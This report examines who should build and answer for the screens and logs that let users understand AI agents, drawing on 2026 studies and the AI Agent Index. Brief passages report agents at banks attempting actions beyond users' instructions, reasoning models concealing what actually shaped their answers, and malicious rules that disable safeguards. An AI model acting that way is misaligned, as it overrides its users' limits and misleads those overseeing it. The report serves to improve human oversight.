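# Who should design the interfaces that let users understand AI agents

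## Agents, their interfaces and the parties who could be responsible

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with limited supervision from its user. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can run code, operate a web browser, edit files or send messages, and it chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has stricter criteria, including the ability to pursue a broad goal and handle vague instructions. Agents that meet these criteria are harder for users to follow, because someone who gives a vague instruction and then leaves the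 agent to work has the most to catch up on.

A user sees only as much of an agent's work as a screen or a log shows. The comprehension interface is everything on a screen or in a log that lets a user learn what an agent did, is doing or will do, and why. It includes progress lines and even log files that nobody opens.

### One task, from instruction to result

Tom's Guide's *7 boring jobs you can hand to an AI agent tonight*, from autumn 2026, suggests having an agent go through the last 24 hours of unread email, summarise each message in a line, flag whatever needs attention today, draft replies to the routine ones, and send nothing without approval. Agent products differ in how much of this work they show the user.

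Before it starts, the agent may present a plan listing the steps it will take. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for interface designers, recommends writing the plan in plain language, so that a traveller can read that the agent will cancel a booking without having to decode the software command. For the inbox, a plan might list opening every unread message and saving the agent's replies as drafts.

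While the agent works, the software around it records a trace, a step-by-step log of the agent's actions, its tool calls (requests to other programs, with their inputs and results) and, where the product shows it, the model's reasoning. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* describes a running log of this kind as a feature of the agents now on sale. Some products replace the full reasoning with a reasoning summary, a shortened version of what the model wrote before acting. Either the full reasoning or the summary may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what actually led to the action.

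The next interface is the approval prompt, where the agent asks the user to allow an action before taking it, such as sending a reply to the landlord. In the inbox task, the user asked for this check. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it is the default for every action, but users can switch it off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving single actions to watching the work and stepping in, though it acknowledges that harder tasks may explain some of the interruptions. If this interpretation is right, experienced users rely far more on the running view of the work than on the prompts.

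Last, the agent delivers a final report: three messages need attention, eight drafts are waiting. A user in a hurry may read nothing else.

The agent also decided what "routine" and "needs attention today" mean, because the instruction didn't define either. Choices like these, which the user's instruction leaves open and the agent makes, are implicit decisions. If the agent files a note from a child's school under things that can wait, the user has only a one-line summary from which to notice the mistake. An agent can make a great many such choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). One instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. These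 figures are rough because they cover one product and rely on an AI model's reading of the transcripts. Many of the agent's choices will not interest anyone, but the user will have trouble spotting the few that matter because nothing marks them.

### Transparency and comprehension

Transparency means that information is available, while comprehension means that the user can answer questions about what happened and act on the answers. A product can make a good deal of information available and still leave users with very little comprehension.

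*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who asks an agent to find out why chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, improves accuracy on some tests and not on others. By the next morning, the agent has processed more than 120 papers, generated 12 hypotheses, run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. It has also cut the model families from six to two and adopted a scoring threshold that threw out partially correct answers. Both choices affect what the findings mean. The log is complete and includes both, but a researcher who doesn't find them will take a result about two model families for a result about six.

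The example is invented, but the accompanying interviews are consistent with it. Suh and colleagues spoke to 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents daily or almost daily. Their agents' runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours, and making sense of the output took from half an hour to more than two hours. All 12 had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. Suh and colleagues point out that asking the agent afterwards helps only in part, because a person has to know what to ask about. The researcher in the example has no reason to suspect that a threshold exists.

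Besides being long, traces can make an agent's assumptions and reasons hard to see. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical teacher who checks an agent's steps for a school trip and still misses its assumption that every pupil lives in the state. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) calls traces "detailed but semantically thin". Its example, which fits the inbox task well, is the question of whether an agent sent an email because the user endorsed it or because the agent inferred from indirect evidence that the user wanted it sent. The trace can contain the same "send" action in both cases.

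Adding detail may therefore make things worse, as *From Review to Reuse* (2026) concludes from earlier studies of agent displays. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) reports a small usability test of a conversational product advisor that explained its ranking and labelled its AI-generated content. The "Why this ranking?" explanation was the most severe problem in the design. Professional knowledge does not remove the difficulty either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 62.6% of survey respondents doubted that agents were taking the actions they reported, and one interviewee said that nobody can really perceive what the sub-agents (helper agents that the main agent starts) are doing.

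Comprehension in this sense can be measured. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested how quickly and accurately eight people answered questions about an agent's run in two different interfaces. Both interfaces offered the same categories of information, so the study compared their displays while holding the amount of disclosure constant. Eight people are too few to settle much about either product, but the study shows how to test comprehension separately from disclosure. Asking users whether they feel informed is a poor substitute, because confidence can rise without much change in accuracy. With a display that Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but the accuracy of their final judgments barely changed.

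### The candidates

Seven parties could plausibly be responsible for the comprehension interface or for some piece of it.

- The model developer trains the underlying AI model. Whether an agent stops to ask when an instruction is unclear depends partly on this training.
- The agent developer builds the product around a model, including the screens, the log and the approval prompts. Sometimes it is the same company, as with Anthropic and Claude Code. Often it isn't: nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues documented rest on just three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini.
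- The deployer configures an agent and puts it to use with staff or customers. This can be a large firm or a single team. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers workspace agents that a team can run on a schedule or place in its Slack channels.
- A standards body writes shared technical specifications, by formal procedure or through an industry consortium. A common format for traces, for instance, would let one display read the logs of many agents.
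- An independent designer is a person or group outside the agent's supply chain who builds a comprehension interface for it. Research prototypes such as Atlas, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, come closest at present.
- The regulator can set rules, demand evidence and impose penalties.
- The user picks the settings, reads the screens (or doesn't) and clicks "allow".

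The distinction between the first two parties matters because they see different things. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. When another company builds an agent on Claude, Anthropic receives separate requests and has no reliable way to join them into a session. A model developer in that position could hardly give the user an account of the whole task, even if it wanted to.

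Anthropic divides its advice along similar lines. It wants model developers to train models to recognise their uncertainty, and product developers to give users "trustworthy visibility" and simple ways to step in. It mostly warns policymakers against prescribing particular forms of interaction, such as human approval of every action. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that last point, since it would have to comply with such rules. Its data give the warning some support, because experienced users move away from approving each action anyway, but the data come from its own product and mostly from programming.

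Research on transparency has paid more attention to who needs it than to who has to provide it. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, sorts earlier work along five axes: what should be transparent, why, how, when, and to whom. The last axis includes end users, developers, auditors, regulators and third parties. No axis covers who has to supply the information.

### Designing, paying and answering

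A party can be responsible for an interface in at least three ways. It can design the interface, which means deciding what the user sees and building it. It can pay for the work, including the designers' wages and testing with real users. Or it can answer for the interface, which means having to explain a failure to someone with the right to ask, and taking the consequences.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) divides accountability into three phases. The paper is about software agents that could themselves take part in accountability, but its scheme comes from the scholar Schillemans and describes human institutions. First, one party gives an account of its conduct. Then the other party questions the account, and the first party defends it. Finally, the other party reaches a judgment and may impose a sanction. A company that publishes a log has completed at most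 the first phase.

Events at American banks in October 2026 show how different parties can hold these roles. Several large banks were restricting outside agents' access to customer accounts after reports that some tools had attempted actions beyond their users' instructions. Some customers had handed over their usernames and passwords, Gulf News reported in *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, relaying Reuters and Axios. There were no confirmed losses.

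Suppose one of these agents makes a payment the customer never intended, after the customer approved a prompt that was easy to misread. The agent developer designed the prompt, but the bank may have to cover the loss, even though it had no say in the wording and may not have known that an agent was logged in. Liability for such payments is unresolved, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Bank of America is working on protocols to determine which party would be liable, and its chief executive says it is working with AI providers to make sure a human authorises any money leaving an account. Meanwhile, the banks are blocking the agents, partly because of authentication and control of the customer experience, and partly because they have few other ways to limit their liability for an interface they cannot change.

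Approval prompts deserve particular suspicion because they shift some of the responsibility for what the agent does onto the user. Once a user has clicked "allow", the developer can argue that the user approved the action. That argument is fair only if the user could understand what clicking would do.

Different parties can take on the three roles. An independent group could design a display, the agent developer could pay for it, and the deployer could answer to its customers when the display misleads them. Whether this would work depends on what each party knows and stands to lose.

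### Why 2026

Agents now run unattended for longer. Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%, timed from when the agent starts until it stops) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The median turn was about 45 seconds, so most use at that point was still a quick back-and-forth. In autumn 2026, an executive at S4 Capital's marketing agency Monks described coding agents that work unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours, in Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. He also said they made no mistakes, but the only support for this is his word. The agency's clients want to see what was "prompted, what was reasoned". The organisers of a 2026 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also write in *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)* that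 commercial agents run for hours or even days.

Use of agents is also spreading. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of projects on GitHub, the main code-hosting site, with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Programmers can tolerate a poor interface fairly well because they can run the code to see whether it works. The products that followed in the autumn reach people who have no similar way to check an agent's work, such as a week of letters to suppliers. Kiplinger lists Microsoft's Autopilot and Google's workplace agent, along with Claude Duet, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which are always-on assistants for professionals and small businesses.

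The first question is who should design these interfaces, who should pay for them and who should be accountable for them. The second is what discourages each party from doing its part. Ignoring the second question could easily lead to giving the job to a company with little reason to do it well.

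## Deciding what users must be able to understand

Before anyone can assign the duty to make an agent understandable, or check whether a company has met it, "understandable" has to mean something that a person can test. One way to get there is to list the questions a user should be able to answer from the screen or the log, correctly and without giving up an afternoon. For the agent that sorts a day's unread email, the list could read:

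1. What did it do? Which messages did the agent open, which drafts did it save, and did it send, move or delete anything?
2. What did it assume? How did it decide that a message was routine, and did that rule come from the user's instruction, from a stored preference or from a guess?
3. What may it do next? Will it stop once it has saved the drafts, or run again tomorrow morning?
4. What can it touch? Can it reach only the inbox, or the calendar, the contacts and the shared files as well?
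5. How can the user stop it or undo its work? Which of its changes are permanent?

Most of these questions have answers in the agent's records or settings, so a tester can mark a user's reply right or wrong. Questions about assumptions are harder to mark, because an agent may leave no record of an option it never considered.

The list follows research on pilots and other people who supervise automatic systems. Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness distinguishes three levels: perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next. Knowing that the agent saved eight drafts is perception. Knowing that it treated the school's note as routine because the note came from a mailing list is comprehension, and expecting it to do the same with next week's note is projection. Knowing what the agent can access or change is also mostly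 projection, since its permissions limit what could happen. A log of actions helps users perceive what the agent did, but it may do little to help them comprehend those actions or project what will happen next.

Endsley's levels describe awareness rather than action, so they don't include stopping and undoing. Both still belong on the list, because seeing a mistake coming does little good for a user who can't find the stop button.

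### The right price for the wrong pupils

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues introduce their path maps with an invented school trip that shows why assumptions should be listed separately. A teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine, giving the ages because children's tickets are probably cheaper. When the agent returns a price, the teacher reviews its actions, confirms that the price matches the aquarium's website, checks it against the budget and tells the agent to buy. On arrival, the school owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that every pupil was a state resident.

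The price was correct for the question the teacher asked. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call such an answer task-valid, meaning that it meets every condition in the request. It was not user-valid, because the request left out something the teacher knew about the pupils. A faithful trace might well have shown the agent reading the residents' price, but as one line among many, with nothing to mark it as a choice. To catch the error, the teacher would have had to stop at that line, wonder whether another price existed and think about where the pupils lived. The teacher could therefore have been able to describe every step the agent took without realising it had assumed that the residents' price applied.

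A more capable model would not fix this by itself, because only the teacher knew the missing fact. The agent could have asked, but a long task contains too many such choices to ask about each one. A short note beside the estimate giving the non-resident price would have been enough if it appeared before the purchase.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a version of that remedy with 48 people, recruited mostly through their university, who knew some statistics but were not experts. Each person considered two questions that an AI agent had analysed: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and how size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. Experts had written nine defensible analyses of each question, with results ranging from negative to positive. For one question, participants saw only the analysis with the lowest or the highest result. For the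 other, they saw a path map, which showed several analyses side by side with the choices behind each. The map included three analyses for half of the participants and all nine for the rest.

Everyone stated a belief before and after looking, and the researchers calculated how far an extreme result had moved each person's belief toward it. Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 5 has given that result a weight of 0.5. The path map reduced overreliance in the sense that it lowered this weight by about 0.28 (plausible range 0.15 to 0.41), and final beliefs landed closer to the middle of the nine analyses. The study could not count correct answers because neither question had a single right one.

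Review took people about 138 seconds longer with the map (the plausible range was 103 to 173). On nine-point scales, they rated the material 0.67 points harder and its presentation 0.41 points harder. They also reported putting slightly more mental effort into learning, but that difference could easily be noise. Two-thirds still preferred the map.

The comparison between three paths and nine is much less certain. With nine, people relied on the extremes a little less, took about 26 seconds longer and found the material somewhat harder, but the range for each difference included zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues see diminishing returns and suggest a sample of paths as a middle ground. That is a reasonable default, mainly because three paths are easier to produce and quicker to read, but with only 24 people per group, the study cannot rule out that nine would be better.

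One result directly supports the aquarium story. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific variable or statistical model to change. People rarely came up with alternatives by themselves, even in a study about data analysis, where questioning the method is part of the job.

The experiment favored the path map in two ways. The single analysis was deliberately extreme, so the map's benefit would probably be smaller with a more typical result. Human experts also supplied the alternatives, whereas a real agent would have to find its own. A map that listed child, adult and group prices but left out residency would not have helped the teacher, and might have reassured them.

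### Six patterns in existing interfaces

Designers have already built displays for most items on the checklist. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems from research papers, product releases and open-source projects. Each system had to be publicly available and interactive, work in several steps, and use tools or carry out actions. Three of the researchers looked for recurring elements in the interfaces and grouped them into six patterns.

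| Pattern | What the user can learn or do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | Follow each step and the stated reason for it, live or afterwards | The stated reasons may not be the real ones; too little detail hides problems and too much buries them |
| Control transfer | Pause the agent, or take over the browser or a step of the work | An action already in progress may go through anyway, or leave no clean way back |
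| Watch mode | Notice that the agent has reached a sensitive place, such as a bank's website, and needs supervision | The software misses a sensitive page, or asks for attention so often that the user drifts off |
| Custom rules | Set how the agent should act and when it must ask | The agent misreads a vague rule or nudges the user towards approval; a malicious rule switches off a safeguard |
| Editable memory | See, correct or delete what the agent has stored or inferred about the user | The developer hides it deep in a settings menu, and wrong inferences stay in use |
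| Sandbox display | See that the agent works in a walled-off environment, and whether the walls still hold | A poor measure of the sandbox's condition makes a broken one look sound |

Of the items on the checklist, the patterns cover what the agent did (visible actions), what it may do next (visible plans), what it can touch (rules and sandboxes) and how to stop it (control transfer). They cover undoing its actions less thoroughly, and Feng and colleagues treat safe rollback as an open design problem.

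The six patterns show an agent's assumptions least well. Editable memory shows what the agent believes about the user from one task to the next, which could include "lives in Washington State". But none of the patterns displays the options an agent passed over in the current task, so a user would learn of those only if the visible reasoning happened to mention them. Feng and colleagues call their list a starting point, and it records what designers had built, not whether anyone understood it. Their policy advice is a matter for the rules on developers and deployers. It includes putting sandbox displays ahead of visible thoughts, because developers have less reason to build sandbox displays.

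Visible reasoning is also the pattern that depends most on the model. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted invented snippets of reasoning into the section where a model thinks before it answers. Across 45,000 samples from three reasoning models, the snippets reliably changed the answers, but the models systematically concealed the influence. A user who asks an agent "why did you do that?" can therefore get a plausible answer that leaves out the actual cause. It is better for an interface to show things the user can check independently, such as the web page the agent read or the sentence in the instruction it relied on.

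Even a faithful reasoning trace can be too long. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes et al., 2026) found that verbose traces can make people perform worse and judge their own performance poorly, according to the summary in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai et al., 2026).

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Training on the long traces of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, improved other models the most, but people rated those traces as the hardest to predict and understand and the most mentally demanding of the versions they saw. They found summaries easier to follow and also rated them as more faithful. That is a little worrying, because such ratings only measure how faithful a text seems, and a fluent summary that leaves out the residency assumption would probably score well.

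### Before the agent starts

The timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. A plan shown before the agent starts is quick to read and comes before any harm. It works well for showing scope, such as which accounts the agent will use and whether it will send anything. It is much less useful for showing assumptions, because the agent makes many of them only after it starts. The aquarium agent, for example, had no assumption about residency to report until it opened the price list.

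Clarifying questions can fill part of the gap, since the agent can ask them when the choice comes up. Anthropic looked at about 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. Claude itself sorted these reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. An agent also can't ask about ambiguities it doesn't notice, and the aquarium agent presumably didn't notice any.

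### While the agent works

Many agent tasks now take a few minutes, which is boring to wait through but too short to start anything else. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten said they often watch the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the agent's traces illegible. A participant without a technical background said of the agent, "I basically trust it." Eleven of the 12 also switched to other work while waiting, and seven mentioned their phones or social media.

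Sidecar, the prototype that came out of these interviews, is a panel beside the agent's chat. A second, smaller AI model reads the run as it happens and lists ideas worth exploring and implicit decisions worth reviewing. In the example given, an agent is building a website for planning a shared meal and has chosen a formula for how many dishes the guests should bring. The panel lists the formula as a decision, and the user can click it to see the code behind it. The user can also ask the panel questions, but the panel can't change the agent's work.

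Sixteen people tried Sidecar, each doing one task with the panel and one without, for about 15 minutes each. Half made short video clips and half built small web tools. Over 119 waits, typically a little over a minute long, people spent 35% of the waiting time away from the agent's tab without Sidecar and 13% with it. On seven-point scales, the median rating for feeling involved in what the AI was doing was 3.5 without the panel and 5 with it, while the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Six participants spotted an unwanted decision while the agent was still working and they could still step in.

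Some of that effort went on suggestions that arrived too fast or looked too far ahead, and some went on decisions at the wrong level. A designer with no coding background saw several real gaps in an algorithm but didn't care, because she had deliberately left the algorithm to the agent. She wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font. A list of implicit decisions therefore has to fit its reader, and a designer and an engineer may need different lists for the same run.

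The evidence on whether Sidecar helps people understand comes from participants' own ratings and remarks. Being on the right tab doesn't show that they understood. Pu and colleagues also acknowledge that the tasks were assigned, that participants had little stake in the results, and that five mentioned novelty as part of the appeal. The study compared the whole panel with no panel, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the decision list and how much from having somewhere to type.

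Researchers disagree about how closely people watch agents outside the laboratory. Anthropic takes interruptions by experienced Claude Code users as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". But *From Review to Reuse* cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which found that developers did little real-time monitoring of coding agents and relied more on review afterwards. Anthropic's breakdown of the interruptions suggests that its reading is a bit generous. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that they were following the work. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without understanding the work. The two findings are compatible if people glance at the screen now and then and do their careful checking at the end.

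### Why people stop reading approval prompts

An approval prompt can address the timing problem by making the agent wait for an answer, but users may stop reading the prompts when there are many of them. Suppose the inbox agent has to ask before it opens each of 60 messages, and all 60 requests are harmless. By the time it asks to send a reply to the landlord, the user has clicked "allow" 60 times, and reading the prompt has never changed the answer. It is then sensible for the user to click "allow" again without reading, even though this is the one request they needed to check.

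*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes this habit, based on interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One checked the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Participants also described approving commands without examining them, and long exchanges in which they said little more than "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". Some did this knowingly because the task was minor or they were in a hurry, while others realised only after something had gone wrong.

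A second weakness of prompts is that each one shows a single action with little of the reasoning that led to it, so even a careful reader can miss a mistake. A request to buy 56 aquarium tickets at the quoted price would have looked fine to the teacher, who had already checked the price, but the mistake was in an earlier choice that no prompt covered.

The evidence that people stop reading approval prompts is weaker than designers suggest. Anthropic's figures show users turning prompts off, not clicking through them, and the recollections of 12 people are weak evidence. But human involvement does fall as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's public API, some form of it accompanied 87% of agent actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so long tasks tend to go without it, even though mistakes have the most time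 to spread there.

*From Review to Reuse* cites work by Zhou and colleagues on the trade-off in when to ask users for confirmation: frequent requests interrupt the automation and add effort, while waiting until the end lets errors accumulate and makes recovery harder.

A better approach is to save prompts for actions that the user can't undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a user would see about eight prompts in a run of 1,000 actions. The 0.8% estimate is rough, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic often couldn't tell real actions from tests. Some reversible actions also deserve a prompt because reversing them is expensive or embarrassing. People would plausibly read eight prompts more carefully than 1,000, but these studies didn't test that, though it would be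 easy to do.

### After the agent finishes

Reviewing an agent's work at the end avoids interruptions and lets the user see the whole task at once, but finished work can look correct even when it has defects. In the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily identified faulty work when the failure was visible, but often missed silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many of those who missed a defect had checked the code, but with generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

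Telling users to "review the output carefully" therefore does little to protect them. An interface can do more by flagging problems they would otherwise miss, such as a step they asked for that the agent never carried out.

The prototype Trace2Flow, from *From Review to Reuse*, partly achieves this. It converts the trace of a finished run into a flowchart whose boxes are steps and whose lines show where the data went. Twenty regular agent users reviewed runs with the flowchart or with only the chat, its progress list and the output. In 15 of 23 sessions with the flowchart (65%), they correctly judged whether the task had succeeded, compared with 7 of 23 without it (30%). They also recalled more of the agent's main steps with the flowchart (94%) than without it (78%).

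The flowchart helped most when the error was visible in its structure. In one task, a list of books should have gone into three sheets, but the prompt left one out, so the flowchart had two branches instead of three. All five people who reviewed that run with the flowchart caught the error, compared with four of six without it. In another task, the prompt mixed up two groups of news articles, so the agent followed it and sent each group to the wrong destination. The share of reviewers who caught that error rose from one in six without the flowchart to five in six with it.

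The flowchart helped least when the agent made an error of judgement. While screening job applicants for a post that required someone based in Europe, the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a European location. Three of six reviewers caught this with the flowchart, and two of six caught it without. The screening steps were in the right order, but the agent misunderstood a word. The aquarium error is similar. A flowchart of the ticket search would show correct steps for looking up the price and adding up the total.

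How people reviewed mattered as well. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet and concluded that the task had worked. Those who compared sources, such as the instruction and the output, were right in 17 of 23. People chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have done better whatever they looked at. Still, designers can easily put the instruction beside the result.

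The headline figure calls for some caution because every run that participants reviewed contained an error, so the correct verdict was always that the task had failed. A display that merely made people suspicious would also have scored well, and the study can't show how often the flowchart would lead users to reject good work. Participants' better recall of the steps suggests real understanding, but a buyer should ask for a test that includes correct runs.

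### Which displays have support, and what they cost

Experiments that measured people's judgments support showing users alternatives and the structure of a finished run. Path maps show assumptions, and flowcharts show what the agent did and in what order. Neither replaces the other, because a flowchart omits the options the agent didn't take and a path map omits much of the routine work. There is evidence that a live list of implicit decisions, as in Sidecar, keeps people engaged and gives them a chance to step in early, but less evidence that it makes their judgments more accurate. The case for showing users long raw reasoning is the weakest. It should remain available to someone investigating a failure, but displaying it does not fulfill a developer's duty to make the agent understandable.

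These experiments did not test plans or stop buttons. The argument for them is simpler and needs little data, because users must know the scope of a task before agreeing to it and be able to end it. Prompts should appear at the irreversible steps.

All of this takes users' time and attention. At 138 extra seconds per result, someone who reviews ten results a day would spend about 23 more minutes on them, and would reasonably refuse to do so for restaurant bookings. Two extra minutes are worth spending on a medical appointment or a large payment. The flowchart study did not report how long review took, which makes it harder to judge whether staff would use such a view. Sidecar adds mental effort rather than minutes, because it fills waiting time that people would otherwise have spent on email or, in some cases, resting. Pu and colleagues concede that not every wait needs filling.

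The figures come from small groups in single sessions, working on tasks they hadn't chosen. Nobody lost money or missed a deadline by getting an answer wrong. Real stakes might make people more careful than the participants were, but months of mostly good results would probably make them less careful, and that second effect matters more for design. Approval prompts would also look effective in a one-hour study, yet they fail once users get bored of them, and a path map could fail the same way by its fiftieth appearance. Until someone runs a longer trial, the safest course is to show only two or three assumptions that would change the result, each with its alternative, before the first step that the user can't undo.

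Somebody then has to decide which two or three choices the agent lists. An agent that made 40 choices while planning the school trip could truthfully list three harmless ones, and the teacher could not tell that residency was missing.

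## Finding out who controls what the user sees

The company whose logo is on the screen may not be the one that left residency off the list. What the teacher sees depends on an AI model, the software that runs it, the websites and programs it uses, the settings chosen by whoever deployed it, and the display. Each can belong to a different organisation. An investigator can find out which of them is keeping information from a user by tracing one fact about the agent's behaviour from its origin to the screen and checking who can record, withhold or change it at each step.

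### Following one fact to the screen

In the school trip example, we can trace how the teacher might learn that the agent used the residents' price. The model reads the aquarium's price list and settles on a figure, and it may or may not mention that choice in its reasoning. Unless somebody runs an open model on their own machines, the reasoning goes first to the model developer, which decides how much to pass on and has commercial reasons for holding it back. According to All Things How, a technology help site, Anthropic's programming interface leaves out Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning by default, and agent developers who want it must switch on a setting called "summarized". An agent developer that keeps this default has no reasoning to show the teacher.

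The model can also change without the agent developer noticing. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents an agent-auditing system that logs both the model name the researcher requests and the name the provider reports, because a name may not always refer to the same underlying model. An agent that flagged residency in March could stop doing so in April, even if the agent developer hadn't changed the product.

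The agent software is the best place to keep a record. The log in that audit system holds the agent's standing instructions, the model's full input at each step, every tool call and every change to a file. With such a log, an agent developer could prove that the non-resident price was in the model's input when it chose the other price. The log also has to link the separate model and tool calls to the same run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, counts a log as covering a whole run only if it does this. Agent developers are free to record much less, and to show users only part of what they record.

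Outside tools also affect what the user sees, and here the tool is the aquarium's website. The agent can report both prices if the site shows them side by side, but it may never load the non-resident price if that price is behind a link. The agent developer can record what the site returned but can't control what the aquarium publishes.

Records of tool use are valuable because they don't have to rely on the model's own account. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the agent writes its own report of an investigation. Three separate programs capture what it did: one sits between the agent and its tools, one records its commands and one monitors the files. After the session, another process compares the report with their records and scores how well they match. For the school trip, such records could show that the agent opened the price list and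 never looked up who counts as a resident, but they couldn't show the agent's reasons.

The deployer then decides how the agent runs for its users. A school might require approval before any purchase, or let the agent buy as soon as it has a price. If the product allows it, the school might also show the detailed log only to its IT staff and give teachers just the result.

The last part is the display, which the agent developer usually builds. In a January 2026 column for @IT, a Japanese site for software developers, one developer complains that the steps many commercial agents display are prepared explanations rather than the model's actual reasoning, and that users can't reach the detailed logs kept inside the service. That is one person's experience, but the accuracy of the display matters because people have little else to go on. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that practitioners' understanding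 of agents was largely confined to what they could observe directly, such as outputs, changes and reasoning traces.

### What 30 products let their users see

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues released in February 2026, provides the broadest evidence on how much reaches the user. They screened 95 candidate products, selected 30 and filled in 45 fields about each, from the company's legal name to the product's stop controls. They relied on public material and opened accounts or demos where they could, but did not test how the agents behave. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries and commented substantively on only four of the 30.

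Ten of the 30 agents show their reasoning and a detailed trace of their actions. Another six show summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls. A teacher using one of those six would read a smooth account of the ticket search but have no list of steps to check it against. The remaining 14 fall into neither group. Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public material whether anyone can monitor a single run of many of the agents sold to businesses.

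Twelve agents offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users once they hit a usage limit. Usage monitoring tracks activity and consumption, and a product can have it without a trace, or vice versa. The lack of monitoring still matters for agents that run on a schedule, because a user who can't see how much an agent has been doing may not realise there is anything to review.

Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others run autonomously but have no documented way to do so: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n, a tool for automating office work. On some business platforms, halting a single task, such as a ticket purchase, requires stopping every agent at once or withdrawing the whole deployment.

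Twenty-three of the products are fully closed, so outsiders can't inspect what information the software discards before displaying the rest. The other seven, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, publish the code of their agent framework. The model layer is more concentrated, since only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run their own models. When Anthropic, Google or OpenAI decides to shorten or withhold reasoning, that can also limit what users see in the many other companies' products that rely on its models. Nine of the 13 business platforms let the customer choose among models from different providers, so the customer can shift control of that layer to another company by changing a setting.

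A well-documented product can still give users a limited view of what the agent does. Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight of the safety fields, yet its entry describes the reasoning it displays as summarised. The documents may also cover the model rather than the agent. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers concentrate on the underlying language model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agents built on it. A buyer could therefore read all of a model's safety report and still not know what the agent's log will contain.

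An entry of "none found" in the Index means that the researchers found no public information about a feature, so the feature may exist. The entries also describe the products as they stood on 31 December 2025. The counts are good evidence that control is split and documentation is patchy, but a buyer should check the current product before judging it by its entry.

### Three companies with different amounts of control

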